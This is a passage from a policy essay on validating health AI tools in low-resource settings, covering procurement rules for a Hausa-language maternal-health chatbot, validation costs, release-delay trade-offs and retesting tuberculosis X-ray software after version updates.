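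Hardware isn't always the obstacle. In one of the twelve projects, hospitals in five African countries supplied ultrasound scans of unborn babies, and researchers in Barcelona analysed them on a single consumer graphics card. The African co-authors received credit for collecting images, but none helped design the study or analyse the results. The paper therefore recommends that partners in joint tests get direct access to the models and lead part of the work. A Nigerian team could then rerun the chatbot's Hausa test next year without asking anyone in Nairobi or California.

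The company probably has to pay for much of the testing, since it expects to earn money from the chatbot. But it should not choose the testers or be able to suppress the results. It could pay a fixed fee into a fund that the ministry or an institute would use to hire the testers.

Procurement rules would give the company a reason to agree. A ministry could refuse to buy a health chatbot without evidence from a comparable setting. It would need to define "comparable", because a seller might argue that Nairobi and Kano are comparable since both are large African cities. The ministry can base the definition on its list of assumptions and require evidence from people who write in the same language and have similar access to nurses and hospitals. The contract should also require the company to notify the ministry before changing the model and let it test the new version first.

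If no company has tested a product in Hausa, such a rule would stop all of them from selling there, and Hausa speakers would get nothing while the tools for English speakers improved every year. A ministry could avoid this by allowing a small first release on condition that the company helps produce the missing evidence, and by paying the full price only if the results are good.

### Whether it costs too much

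Running the model costs much less than paying people to assess its answers. Ireri and colleagues report that leading models cost $10 or more per million output tokens, the word fragments that models write in. At $10 per million, generating 9,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost $90. If two native speakers each spent three minutes on every answer, they would need 900 hours in total, or 300 hours for the pooled version with 3,000 tests. Following thousands of women for months would cost far more than running the model or assessing its answers.

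Whether validation costs too much depends on the size of the programme. Ireri and colleagues describe a $50 million plan by the Gates Foundation and OpenAI to bring AI tools to 1,000 clinics in Rwanda and other African countries. Even a $250,000 validation would take only half a percent of that budget. The same study would be far too expensive for a charity with 2,000 users. The charity could instead limit its chatbot to questions where a mistake does little harm, or use a test someone else has already done in a similar place.

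A simpler method may also be good enough. Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding*, considered the full toolkit study impractical for some programmes. Working in a crowded part of Manila, they ran the tuberculosis software on X-rays they already had and chose a threshold of 25 because it would refer about 35% of people for testing, the same share as their radiologists. After two weeks the referral rate had reached 37.5%, so they raised the threshold to 28, and later to 32 after looking at the data and asking the staff. Over about a year the programme screened 14,739 people and found 633 cases.

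This kept the laboratory's workload manageable, but it left no way to tell how many cases the software missed, because people with low scores and no symptoms got no laboratory test. Screening found tuberculosis in 4.9% of people before the last change and 4.2% after it. The software may have missed some cases at the higher threshold, or the later groups may have been healthier. Testing a random sample of low scorers would have helped to separate the two explanations and cost far less than testing everyone.

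### Whether it delays useful tools

Testing a tool before release can prevent more harm overall, even though people may die during the delay if the tool works. Suppose the ministry thinks there is a 70% chance that the chatbot will prevent 20 serious harms a month, and a 30% chance that it will cause 40. If the ministry releases it now and runs it for two years, it can expect to prevent a net 2 harms a month, or 48 in all. If it first spends three months on a test that reliably shows whether the chatbot helps, and releases it only if it does, it can expect to prevent 14 a month for the remaining 21 months, or 294.

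Immediate release becomes the better choice if the ministry has good reason to be confident that the chatbot helps. At 95% confidence, immediate release prevents an expected 408 harms, while testing first prevents 399. The objection is therefore right about tools with strong evidence from a similar setting. It is weakest for the first tool of its kind in a new language, where nobody has grounds for 95% confidence.

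The example overstates the case for testing first, because it assumes that nobody would notice the harm from immediate release for two years and that a three-month test would be perfectly reliable, which no such test is. A staged release has some of the advantages of both approaches, because ten clinics can benefit while the others serve as the comparison. The ministry should also consider what women will do in the meantime. If many of them are already asking a general chatbot that nobody has tested in Hausa, holding back a better one may not protect them.

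### Whether testing can keep up with model updates

The tuberculosis programmes have run into this problem. In *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs*, Codlin, Vo and colleagues (2025) ran two versions of the same software on X-rays from 2,708 people in Ho Chi Minh City. The newer version was slightly better overall at telling people with tuberculosis from people without it. But it gave higher scores to almost everyone, so a threshold chosen for the old version did not suit the new one.

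| | Threshold | Cases found | People without tuberculosis correctly cleared | Laboratory tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 0.217 | 90.4% | 45.8% | 1,568 |
| New version, old threshold | 0.217 | 96.4% | 23.1% | 2,138 |
| New version, new threshold | 0.480 | 90.4% | 43.2% | 1,633 |

A programme that installed the update and changed nothing else would have needed 36% more laboratory tests to find 7% more cases. That could overwhelm a small laboratory, even though the software had improved. The Stop TB Partnership, an international organization that advises such programmes, warns that no single threshold gives the same results across products, versions and uses. Codlin and colleagues complain that developers give little guidance on what has changed, and Qin and colleagues call for a global strategy to validate new versions.

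The ministry can retest the chatbot without starting again if it stores its Hausa messages, much as Codlin and colleagues used stored X-rays with known results. Running 3,000 messages through a new version would cost about $30. Native speakers would then read only the answers whose advice had changed, plus a random sample of the rest. If the advice changed in 5% of answers, two people would each read 150 answers. At three minutes per answer, that would take 15 hours in total, not counting the random sample. The ministry should keep some messages secret and replace them regularly, because a developer that has seen the test can train its model to pass it.

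This quick test covers only the model. If the update also changes how the chatbot asks questions, women may describe their symptoms differently, and the stored messages won't show it. In that case the ministry needs another silent run or a small first release. Until it has the results, it can keep using the old version if the contract requires the company to keep it available.
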